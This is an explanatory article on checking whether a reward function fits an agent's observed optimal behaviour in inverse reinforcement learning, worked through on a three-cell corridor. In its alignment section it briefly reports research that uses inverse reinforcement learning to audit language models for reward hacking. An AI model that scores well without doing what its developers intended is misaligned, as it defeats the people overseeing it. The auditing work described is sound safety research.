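# Testing whether an inferred reward is consistent with observed optimal behaviour

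## What does it mean for a reward to fit observed behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, which gives each situation a numerical score, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The agent may be a driver, a mouse in a maze, a visitor to a website or a trained language model.

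Most work on IRL is about finding a reward. A narrower question to answer first is whether a candidate reward is consistent with what the agent did, assuming the agent behaves optimally. For small problems, a computer can answer this exactly. The result is hard to interpret, though, because a great many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour.

### Environments, policies and values

IRL papers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call everything except the reward the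 *environment*. This split is convenient because the observer typically knows the environment but not the reward.

The example throughout is a corridor of three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in order. In each cell the agent can go left, go right or stay. Moves always succeed, except that a step into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. On every time step the agent collects a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on its current cell $s$, so three numbers describe the whole reward. For example, $(0, 0, 1)$ means nothing in cells 1 and 2 and one unit per step in cell 3.

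A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or its action probabilities if it randomises. The agent in the corridor walks right until it reaches cell 3 and then stays there. The *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects along the way, each discounted by how late it comes:

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a unit of reward ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. There is no need to add up an infinite series to find it, because values in neighbouring states constrain one another. The value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted average value of the states that come next. This is the Bellman equation:

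$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Suppose the reward is $(0, 0, 1)$. The agent stays in cell 3, so $V(3) = 1 + 0.9\,V(3)$, which gives $V(3) = 10$. Cell 2 has zero reward and leads to cell 3, so $V(2) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Cell 1 also has zero reward and leads to cell 2, so $V(1) = 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

To judge the policy, the observer also needs to know what the agent passed up. The *Q-value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

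$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

For the corridor under $(0, 0, 1)$ the Q-values are:

| Cell | left | stay | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |

In every row the agent's own action has the highest number (in cell 3 it ties with walking into the wall). No single departure from the policy would raise the return, and a standard result of dynamic programming guarantees that in that case no longer or cleverer departure would either. The policy is *optimal*. Its values then satisfy a second form of the Bellman equation, in which the best available action replaces the policy's action:

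$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires an optimal policy to choose optimal actions in every state, including states it never enters. A weaker standard requires only the highest expected return from the states where the agent starts. Suppose the corridor agent always starts in cell 2 and never enters cell 1. A bad choice of action in cell 1 would not reduce its expected return, so its policy could still meet the weaker standard while failing the stricter one. The choice of standard matters when the data cover only part of the environment.

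Under the weaker standard, we can calculate the return from how often the agent visits each cell, with later visits discounted. If the agent starts in cell 1, these discounted frequencies are 1 for cell 1, 0.9 for cell 2, and $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$ for cell 3. Together they make up the policy's *occupancy measure*. For any reward $R$, the return from cell 1 is $1 \times R(1) + 0.9 \times R(2) + 8.1 \times R(3)$. Skalse and Abate point out that the frequencies depend only on the policy and the environment, and that the return is linear in the reward.

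Authors also differ on what a reward may depend on. Amin and Singh let it depend only on the state, others on the state and action, and Skalse and Abate on the state, action and next state. Within one environment, including the next state is unnecessary, because averaging over it gives a reward on state and action that ranks all policies the same way. But that average uses the transition probabilities, so the two rewards can rank policies differently when those probabilities change.

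### Three questions that are easy to run together

Amin and Singh describe the basic problem of IRL as whether, given a known environment and an optimal policy, one can deduce the reward function that makes the policy optimal. They immediately note that there may be infinitely many such functions, though their phrasing suggests only one. An observer might want to know three different things.

To test whether a candidate reward fits the behaviour, the observer checks whether the observed policy is optimal under it. The policy is optimal under $(0, 0, 1)$, as the table above shows. It is not optimal under $(1, 0, 0)$, because an agent starting in cell 1 could stay there and collect 10, while the agent that walks right collects 1 and then nothing. The difference of 9 is the *suboptimality gap*, which is the best return achievable under a reward minus the observed policy's return under that reward.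 By the weaker standard, a reward fits when this gap is zero.

The observer now wants to find every reward that fits the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) follows recent usage in calling this collection the *feasible reward set*. It always contains the constant rewards, under which all behaviours are equally good. It also contains many other rewards, such as $(0.5, 0, 1)$, which gives the agent more reward in cell 1 than in cell 2. Under this reward, the values of walking right from cells 1, 2 and 3 are 8.6, 9 and 10. Staying in cell 1 for one more step would yield $0.5 + 0.9 \times 8.6 = 8.24$, which is less than 8.6, and turning back from cell 2 would yield 7.74, which is less than 9. This reward therefore fits, because the reward in cell 1 is too small to justify delaying the walk to cell 3.

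*Which reward does the agent have?* Behaviour in the corridor can't show whether the reward is $(0, 0, 1)$ or $(0.5, 0, 1)$, because agents with either reward walk right and stay. They behave differently only if something changes. For example, if a wall is added between cells 2 and 3, an agent in cell 2 with the reward $(0.5, 0, 1)$ goes back to cell 1, while one with $(0, 0, 1)$ has no reason to prefer either cell.

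The consistency check tests whether a single candidate reward fits the observed behaviour. If the candidate fails, then, given the assumptions, the agent does not have that reward. A candidate that passes is in the feasible set, but the check gives no reason to prefer it to the other rewards in that set.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate note that someone who wants a machine to copy a skill can accept a reward that misdescribes the demonstrator's intentions, provided the copying goes well, while someone who wants to understand the demonstrator needs a reward that describes those intentions correctly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar distinction through economics, citing Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when policy changes. A reward that reproduces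 old behaviour may therefore mispredict behaviour under new conditions, so an observer who wants to predict that behaviour needs the particular reward the agent faces.

### What the observer sees and what it has to assume

The calculations above took the agent's full policy as given. Amin and Singh call this the policy observation setting and admit that this assumption is often too strong. In their trajectory observation setting, the observer sees only sequences of states and actions, which reveal the policy only in the states the agent visited. For example, an observer who only ever sees the corridor agent start in cell 2 doesn't learn what it would do in cell 1. A reward then counts as consistent if some choice of the missing actions makes the completed policy optimal.

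If an agent visits every state, its policy can be recovered from a long enough record by counting, because the share of visits to a state on which the agent took an action converges to the probability of that action. Cao and colleagues note that counting also recovers the transition probabilities, provided the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. An agent that randomises over all its actions does this, but an exactly optimal agent typically settles on one action per state. The agent in the corridor never goes left, so no amount of observation shows where going left would lead.

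The check therefore needs outside knowledge of the environment, and the result can depend on that knowledge. If the floor of the corridor were a conveyor belt that carried the agent right whatever it did, the agent's path would look the same, but every reward would fit because no action would make any difference.

Whether a reward fits the behaviour also depends on the discount factor. Under $(0.5, 0, 1)$, staying in cell 1 forever is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ and walking right is worth $0.5 + \gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, so walking right is at least as good only if $\gamma$ is 0.5 or more. At 0.9 the reward passes by a wide margin. At 0.4 it fails on the same behaviour, because staying is worth about 0.83 and walking about 0.77. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even a mild error about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

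The remaining assumption is about how an agent's behaviour depends on what it wants, which Skalse and Abate call a *behavioural model*. The simplest is exact optimality, where the agent always chooses a best action. In the other common models, the agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best, which is plainly true of people. Exact optimality is still the natural place to begin because it turns the question of fit into a set of linear constraints on the reward.

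### Where the problem comes from

The question is older than reinforcement learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, called it the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices (total costs) for which a given control law (policy) is optimal. He solved it for the narrow case where the system and the control law are linear and unchanging, the controller can measure every state variable, there is a single control variable, and the cost is quadratic. His main theorem gives a condition that a stable control law must meet to be optimal for at least one such cost, and some stable control laws do not meet it. Roughly, feedback must dampen the effect of variations in the system's components at every frequency.

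A control system can fail Kalman's test because he restricted the costs in advance. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, warned that with a free choice of loss function one can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one. They wanted to apply Kalman's question to people steering machines and find out what a human operator optimises, if anything. They computed the cost that each of several existing mathematical models of human operators would minimise. The data were inconclusive, though some trends agreed with the idea that operators optimise.

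Economists studied related problems in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work on determining utilities when an action's outcome is immediate. They also cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of a dynamic problem, which inferred wages from observed demand for labour.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the question to machine learning. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them, two for a fully known policy and one for a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell called the abundance of fitting rewards "degeneracy"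 and dealt with it by heuristics, preferring rewards that distinguish the observed policy as much as possible from other policies. Such heuristics select one of the fitting rewards but add no evidence that the agent has that reward.

### Why alignment research takes an interest

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: teaching machines skills by demonstration and finding out what a natural system optimises. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has a version of each.

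One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is to learn what people want. Writing a reward by hand is hard even for driving, which involves trade-offs between speed, following distance and lane changes, and it is harder still for human values in general. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead formalise learning the reward as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what it is. A robot that settles on a reward merely because it fits the behaviour seen so far may serve the person badly when circumstances change.

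The other is learning what a trained system pursues. Developers choose a language model's training signal, but the objective the model ends up with isn't written down anywhere. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treat a model's outputs as demonstrations and infer a reward from them. In their main experiment, they first trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they had a known answer to compare with. They then contrasted its completions with those of a baseline model on the same prompts. Because several rewards can explain the same outputs, they estimate a probability distribution over rewards and treat a wide one as a warning that the evidence leaves many candidates open. They assume only a noisy preference for better completions, which is looser than exact optimality, but the ambiguity remains. *IR$^3$* (2026) applies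 IRL to models trained with human feedback to find features of the recovered reward that correspond to reward hacking, meaning ways of scoring well without doing what the developers intended. *IR$^3$* notes that IRL has so far rarely been used for such after-the-fact auditing.

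## Which rewards make an observed policy optimal?

A table of Q-values shows whether one reward fits the behaviour, but each new candidate needs a new table. Ng and Russell found a set of linear inequalities for testing any state-only reward. The observer can compute their coefficients from the environment and the policy before considering any candidate.

### Ng and Russell's theorem

Number the states from 1 to $n$. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $n \times n$ matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Row $s$ holds the probabilities of where action $a$ leads from state $s$, so it sums to 1. The matrix $P_\pi$ takes each row from the matrix of the action that the policy chooses in that state, and so describes how the agent actually moves. Let $R$ be the column of the $n$ rewards and $I$ the identity matrix. In the notation of Amin and Singh, a policy $\pi$ is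 optimal for $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0,$$

where the inequality has to hold in every row.

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. In matrix form, the Bellman equation for the policy is $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which rearranges to $(I - \gamma P_\pi)V = R$, so $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the policy's value function. The inverse exists when $\gamma$ is below 1, because the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$ then converges to it. The inverse's entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$.

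Multiplying the value function by $P_a$ gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state if the agent takes action $a$. Multiplying by $P_\pi$ gives the same quantity for the action the agent's policy chooses. The condition is therefore that, in every state, the agent's action gives at least as high an expected next-state value as any other action.

Amin and Singh call the components of $P_a(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ Q-values. This is correct under their convention, in which the agent receives a state's reward on arriving there. In the convention used here, the Q-value is $R(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times that component. Neither $R(s)$ nor $\gamma$ depends on the action, so both conventions rank the actions the same way.

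### The proof

The proof first shows that a policy is optimal in every state exactly when no single action beats it anywhere. Write $V$ for the policy's value function. The claim is that $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every state and action,

$$V(s) \;\geq\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose these inequalities hold, and let $\sigma$ be any other policy. Then $V \geq R + \gamma P_\sigma V$. Since $P_\sigma$ has no negative entries, we can substitute the inequality into its own right-hand side and get $V \geq R + \gamma P_\sigma R + \gamma^2 P_\sigma^2 V$. If we keep substituting, the last term shrinks to zero and the rest adds up to $V^\sigma$, the value function of $\sigma$. So $V \geq V^\sigma$.

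Now suppose the inequality fails for some action $a$ in some state $s$. Let $\sigma$ take $a$ in $s$ and agree with $\pi$ everywhere else. Then $V \leq R + \gamma P_\sigma V$, with strict inequality in $s$, and the same substitution shows that $\sigma$ is at least as good as $\pi$ everywhere and better in $s$. The intuition, given in the Tel Aviv University lecture slides *Algorithms*, is that if taking $a$ is an improvement on the first visit to $s$, it is also one on every later visit.

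The next step removes the current reward. For the agent's own action, the Bellman equation gives $V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))V(s')$. Substituting this for the left-hand side of the inequality puts $R(s)$ on both sides, so it cancels, as does the factor $\gamma$, which leaves $P_\pi V \geq P_a V$. Oh's lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same cancellation. The rewards cancel only because they depend on the state alone. If they also depended on the action, the two sides would contain different immediate rewards.

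Replacing $V$ by $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the theorem.

The theorem also covers agents that randomise, in which case each row of $P_\pi$ is an average over the actions the agent uses. The theorem requires the average next-state value to be at least as high as that of each single action. An average is as high as its highest term only if all its terms are equal, so the agent must be indifferent between the actions it mixes.

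### The corridor's constraints

In the corridor the agent moves from cell 1 to cell 2, from cell 2 to cell 3, and then stays. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9\,P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of the inverse contains the discounted visits from cell 1 (1, 0.9 and 8.1) that make up the occupancy measure found earlier. Multiplying by an unknown reward $(R_1, R_2, R_3)$ gives the values

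$$V(1) = R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 8.1R_3, \qquad V(2) = R_2 + 9R_3, \qquad V(3) = 10R_3.$$

In each cell the agent passes up two actions, so there are six inequalities to write down. In cell 1, going left and staying both leave the agent where it is, and each requires $V(2) \geq V(1)$. In cell 2, staying requires $V(3) \geq V(2)$ and going left requires $V(3) \geq V(1)$. In cell 3, going left requires $V(3) \geq V(2)$ again, while walking into the wall has the same effect as staying and requires only $0 \geq 0$. All six amount to $V(1) \leq V(2) \leq V(3)$. In terms of the rewards, this is

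$$R_2 \leq R_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_1 \leq 0.1\,R_2 + 0.9\,R_3.$$

The right-hand side of the condition on $R_1$ is the discounted average reward per step for an agent that starts in cell 2. The single step in cell 2 has weight 0.1, and the later steps in cell 3 have a combined weight of 0.9. For a general discount factor $\gamma$, these weights are $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. If an extra step in cell 1 gives more reward than this average, the agent gets a higher return by delaying its walk.

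| Reward | $R_2 \leq R_3$ | $R_1 \leq 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$ | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 0.9 | yes |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 0.95 | yes |
| (0.95, 0, 1) | 0 ≤ 1 | 0.95 > 0.9 | no |

The reward $(0.95, 0, 1)$ doesn't make the observed policy optimal, even though cell 3 still has the highest reward. Staying in cell 1 forever is worth $0.95/0.1 = 9.5$, whereas leaving is worth $0.95 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.05$. To reach cell 3, the agent has to cross cell 2, where it gets no reward, and the slightly higher reward in cell 3 doesn't make up for that.

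The suboptimality gap can be much larger than the amount by which a reward violates a constraint. Here the violation is 0.05, so staying in cell 1 for one extra step before leaving would gain $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$. An agent that stays forever gains this again at every step, for a discounted total of $0.045/0.1 = 0.45$, the difference between 9.5 and 9.05. With a discount factor closer to 1, a violation small enough to be mistaken for rounding error can correspond to a substantial loss.

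### Why the solutions form a cone

For a known environment and policy, $(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ is a matrix of known numbers. Each row gives the coefficients of one inequality, $c_1R_1 + \dots + c_nR_n \geq 0$. These coefficients depend nonlinearly on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, but the inequality is linear in the unknown rewards. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and a deterministic policy, there are $n(m-1)$ inequalities, because the action the policy chooses in each state gives only $0 \geq 0$.

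All of the inequalities have zero on the right-hand side, so if a reward satisfies them, any positive multiple of it does too, and if two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum. The rewards that satisfy them therefore form a convex cone. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a Brown University lecture on Ng and Russell's method, notes that an observer could give the inequalities to a linear-programming solver with no objective, but that the zero reward would always be an acceptable answer.

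In the corridor, the cone is a wedge whose two flat sides lie in the planes $R_2 = R_3$ and $R_1 = 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$ and meet along the line of constant rewards. Constant rewards satisfy every constraint with equality in any environment, because each row of coefficients sums to zero. They therefore lie on the cone's boundary, where rounding errors could make them fail the check, so a program that runs it should allow a small tolerance.

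The cone extends to infinity, so Amin and Singh also require each reward to lie between a minimum and a maximum. These bounds reduce the cone to a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. If rewards in the corridor must lie between 0 and 1, the polytope is a pyramid with its tip at $(0,0,0)$ and the corners of its base at $(0,0,1)$, $(0.9,0,1)$, $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Its volume is about 0.317, so a reward picked at random from the unit cube has about a one-in-three chance of making the observed policy optimal. Cell 3 has the highest reward in a third of the cube, and 95% of those rewards make the policy optimal. So from watching the agent walk right and stop, we learn little more than that cell 3 has the highest reward.

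### Optimal everywhere, or only from the start?

The theorem's condition applies to every state, including those the agent never visits. Suppose the agent always starts in cell 3 and stays there, and the observer knows that it would walk right if placed in cell 1. The reward $(0.95, 0, 1)$ still fails the condition because walking right from cell 1 is not optimal. But the agent collects 10 by staying in cell 3, while the best it could do by going to cell 1 is to stay there, which is worth $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 9.5 = 8.695$. Staying in cell 3 is therefore optimal, so $(0.95, 0, 1)$ passes the weaker standard, which only requires the policy to be optimal from the agent's starting state.

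Comparing the observed return with the returns of all other policies gives the exact constraints for each starting cell:

| Agent starts in | Constraints | Largest $R_1$ that fits if $R_2 = 0$, $R_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | $R_2 \leq R_3$ and $R_1 \leq 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$ | 0.9 |
| cell 2 | $R_2 \leq R_3$ and $R_1 \leq R_3$ | 1 |
| cell 3 | $R_2 \leq R_3$ and $0.9R_1 + 0.1R_2 \leq R_3$ | about 1.11 |

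An agent that starts in cell 1 passes through every cell, so the constraints are the same as the theorem's. In general, the two standards agree whenever the agent has some chance of reaching every state. When the agent starts in cell 3, even $(1.1, 0, 1)$ fits, although cell 1 has a higher reward than cell 3. Walking to cell 1 and staying there is worth $1 + 0.81 \times 11 = 9.91$, which is less than the 10 from staying in cell 3. The agent's behaviour therefore shows only that going to cell 1 isn't worth more than staying, not that cell 3 has the highest reward.

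Papers use both standards. Amin and Singh require optimality in every state, while Kim and colleagues measure the return from a fixed distribution over starting states. The appropriate standard depends on how the agent arrived at its policy. If the agent planned its actions for the whole environment in advance, its choices in unvisited states are evidence about its reward, and the observer should use them. An agent that learned by trial and error, starting from cell 3, may never have had a reason to learn the best action in cell 1. If its true reward is $(0.95, 0, 1)$ and it would arbitrarily move right from cell 1, the stricter standard rejects the true reward. The weaker standard avoids this mistake but accepts more rewards.

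The weaker standard also suits an observer who has seen the agent act only in the states it reaches. If the agent starts in cell 3, its actions in cells 1 and 2 are unknown, and there are nine ways to fill them in. A reward meets this standard exactly when at least one of the nine completed policies is optimal in every state. The observer could run Ng and Russell's test on all nine, but each additional unvisited state multiplies the number of completions. Linear programming can test the reward without enumerating them.

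### A certificate from linear programming

Suppose someone proposes a number $v(s)$ for each state, and these numbers satisfy the Bellman inequalities

$$v(s) \;\geq\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The reward is written $r(s,a)$ because this form of the test allows it to depend on the action. By the substitution argument in the proof above, $v(s)$ is then at least as large as the return of any policy that starts in $s$. The function $v$ need not be the value function of any particular policy, but if the observed policy's return reaches this upper limit, the policy must be optimal.

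Let $\mu_0(s)$ be the probability that the agent starts in state $s$. A reward fits the observed behaviour, judged from the start, if and only if some $v$ satisfies the Bellman inequalities and also

$$\sum_{s} \mu_0(s)\,v(s) \;=\; \text{the observed policy's expected return under } r.$$

Kim and colleagues derive this from a standard pair of linear programs. One of them looks for the smallest average $v$ that satisfies the Bellman inequalities. The other, its dual, looks for the occupancy measure $d$ with the highest return $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. The numbers $d(s,a)$ can't be negative, and they have to balance:

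$$\sum_{a} d(s',a) \;=\; \mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The discounted time the agent spends in a state equals its chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. For the corridor agent that starts in cell 1, the balance for cell 3 is $8.1 = 0.9 \times (0.9 + 8.1)$. (Kim and colleagues multiply everything by $1-\gamma$, so that the occupancy measure sums to 1.)

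The minimum of the first program is at least the maximum of the second. The duality gap is the difference between the value of a proposed $v$ and the return of a proposed $d$. Strong duality, a general theorem about linear programs, guarantees that the two best values are equal, so an optimal policy always has a $v$ that brings the gap to zero. The observed occupancy measure comes from a real policy and therefore already satisfies the balance constraints, so the observer only has to check the Bellman inequalities and that the gap is zero.

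For the reward $(0.95, 0, 1)$, the values $v = (9.5,\ 9,\ 10)$ satisfy all nine Bellman inequalities. For example, stepping right from cell 1 gives $0.95 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.05$, which is below 9.5. If the agent starts in cell 3, its return of 10 equals $v(3)$, so the reward is consistent with its behaviour. If it starts in cell 1, the reward is inconsistent with its behaviour, because its return is only 9.05 and the inequality for staying, $v(1) \geq 0.95 + 0.9\,v(1)$, requires $v(1)$ to be at least 9.5.

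If the gap is zero, the Bellman inequality must hold with equality for each state and action that the agent uses, but it may be strict for the others. The test therefore requires no information about what the agent would do in states it never visits. It replaces the nine completed policies with one set of linear constraints, with $v(s)$ as extra unknowns.

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves a version of this result for continuous states and actions, using costs in place of rewards and requiring that they don't change too abruptly. The costs that make the observed policy optimal again form a closed convex cone. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) loosens the condition by allowing a small positive duality gap, partly because estimated data rarely satisfy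 an exact equality and partly to admit agents that are only nearly optimal.

### The normal cone

The duality form has a geometric counterpart. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, and the points for all policies form a polytope. The return is a linear function on this polytope, so each reward defines a direction. A policy is optimal for a reward if no point of the polytope lies further in that direction than the policy's own. The rewards that make a policy optimal are therefore the directions in which its point is furthest, and these form the *normal cone* at that point.

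Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 of the corridor, rewards depend only on the state, and we scale the visits to add up to 1. Staying in cell 1 gives the point $(1, 0, 0)$, walking to cell 2 and stopping there gives $(0.1, 0.9, 0)$, and the observed policy gives $(0.1, 0.09, 0.81)$. These points are the corners of a triangle, and every other policy, such as pacing back and forth between cells 1 and 2, lies on an edge or inside. The observed policy is therefore optimal if and only if it earns at least as much as the policies at the other two corners. Each comparison gives one of the theorem's two constraints. Comparing it with staying in cell 1 gives $-0.9R_1 + 0.09R_2 + 0.81R_3 \geq 0$, which after division by 0.9 is $R_1 \leq 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$. Comparing it with stopping in cell 2 gives $R_2 \leq R_3$.

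The picture also shows why some behaviour is more informative. A policy at a corner is optimal for many reward directions. A policy in the middle of an edge is a mixture of the two plans at its ends and is optimal only if they are equally good, so the observer learns an equation, not just an inequality. A policy in the interior of the triangle is optimal only if all plans are equally good, which leaves only constant rewards.

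### Rewards that depend on the action

When the reward may depend on the action, the current reward no longer cancels and Ng and Russell's inequality doesn't apply as it stands. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, describe the feasible set for this case with an explicit formula. Under the standard of optimality in every state, a reward fits if and only if it has the form

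$$r(s,a) \;=\; V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') \;-\; \zeta(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state and $\zeta$ is a penalty that is zero for the actions the agent takes and zero or more for the others.

If a reward has this form, the penalty is zero for the action the agent takes, so the formula rearranges to the Bellman equation and $V$ is the policy's value function. Any other action has Q-value $V(s) - \zeta(s,a)$, which is no higher than $V(s)$, so the policy is optimal. Conversely, any reward that makes the policy optimal can be written in this form, where $V$ is the policy's value function and $\zeta(s,a)$ is the return the agent would lose by taking $a$ once and then following the policy. If the penalty is strictly positive for every action the agent doesn't take, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

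With this formula, the observer can produce candidate rewards, which an inequality can only test. In the corridor, the observer could choose $V = (8.1,\ 9,\ 10)$, the value function under the reward $(0, 0, 1)$. The formula then gives a reward of $8.1 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0$ for stepping right from cell 1, and $8.1 - 0.9 \times 8.1 = 0.81$ minus a penalty of the observer's choosing for staying there. The agent's behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward of at most 0.81 for staying in cell 1, including large negative ones.

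The part of the formula that contains $V$ depends on the environment but not on the behaviour. Metelli and colleagues interpret it as potential shaping, a change to the reward that doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The observed behaviour affects the formula only through the penalties, and only by identifying which actions the agent did not take. We still don't know how much the agent preferred the actions it took.

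The corridor has nine state-action pairs, so a reward consists of nine numbers. The observer can freely choose three values of $V$ and six penalties, also nine numbers. The feasible set therefore has as many dimensions as the space of all rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives this result for exact optimality in general. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the feasible set in the same way for tasks with a fixed number of steps, with a separate $V$ and separate penalties for each step.

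State-only rewards make up a small part of this set, and their penalties can't be chosen freely. Because all actions in a state must have the same reward, $\zeta(s,a)$ must equal $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected next value under the agent's action and under $a$. Requiring the penalties to be nonnegative then gives exactly Ng and Russell's inequality.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) derive the corresponding description for optimality from the starting state. Each reward in the normal cone at the observed occupancy measure is a potential-shaping term minus a non-negative penalty on state-action pairs the agent never uses. In a state the agent never visits, every pair is unused, including the action its policy would choose there. This is why $(0.95, 0, 1)$ passes for the agent that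 starts in cell 3. With $V = (9.5,\ 9,\ 10)$, the formula needs a penalty of 0.45 for stepping right from cell 1. Optimality from the starting state allows this penalty because the agent never visits cell 1, although the stricter standard of optimality in every state forbids it because the agent's policy would step right there.

Their description has a further term for agents that must obey limits, such as a cap on how often they do something risky. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent in a single state chooses between two actions and takes the second three quarters of the time. An observer who knows of no limit concludes that the two actions have equal reward, since otherwise the agent wouldn't mix them. But if a rule allows the second action at most three quarters of the time, the agent may strongly prefer it and take it as often as the rule allows. Any reward that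 is at least as high for the second action as for the first then fits the behaviour. An observer who overlooks such a rule can therefore reject the agent's true reward.

### Two ways to run the check

An observer can test a candidate reward by checking whether it satisfies Ng and Russell's constraints, or by computing the best return achievable under that reward and comparing it with the observed policy's return.

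Substitution doesn't require optimisation. The observer solves the linear system $(I - \gamma P_\pi)V = R$ once and then, in each state, compares the agent's action with the alternatives. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, solving the system by elimination takes about 330 million multiplications and the comparison takes about 10 million more, which is trivial for a laptop. To test many candidate rewards, the observer can compute the constraint coefficients once and reuse them.

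Solving the environment means finding the optimal value function for the candidate reward. A common method, value iteration, starts from a guess and applies the optimal Bellman equation repeatedly. Each sweep over the same environment takes about 10 million multiplications and multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes up to 66 sweeps at a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 688 at 0.99. The number of multiplications is within a factor of two or so of substitution at 0.9, but can be about twenty times higher at 0.99. Solving also gives the observer the suboptimality gap, which measures how far the observed policy falls short of optimal under a reward that fails the test. If the solver also takes the starting states into account, the comparison applies the weaker standard directly.

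Policy iteration, another standard method, evaluates a policy, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. If it starts from the observed policy, its first round is the substitution check. The method stops there if the reward fits. Otherwise, the observer can let it continue until it finds an optimal policy, and use that policy to compute the gap.

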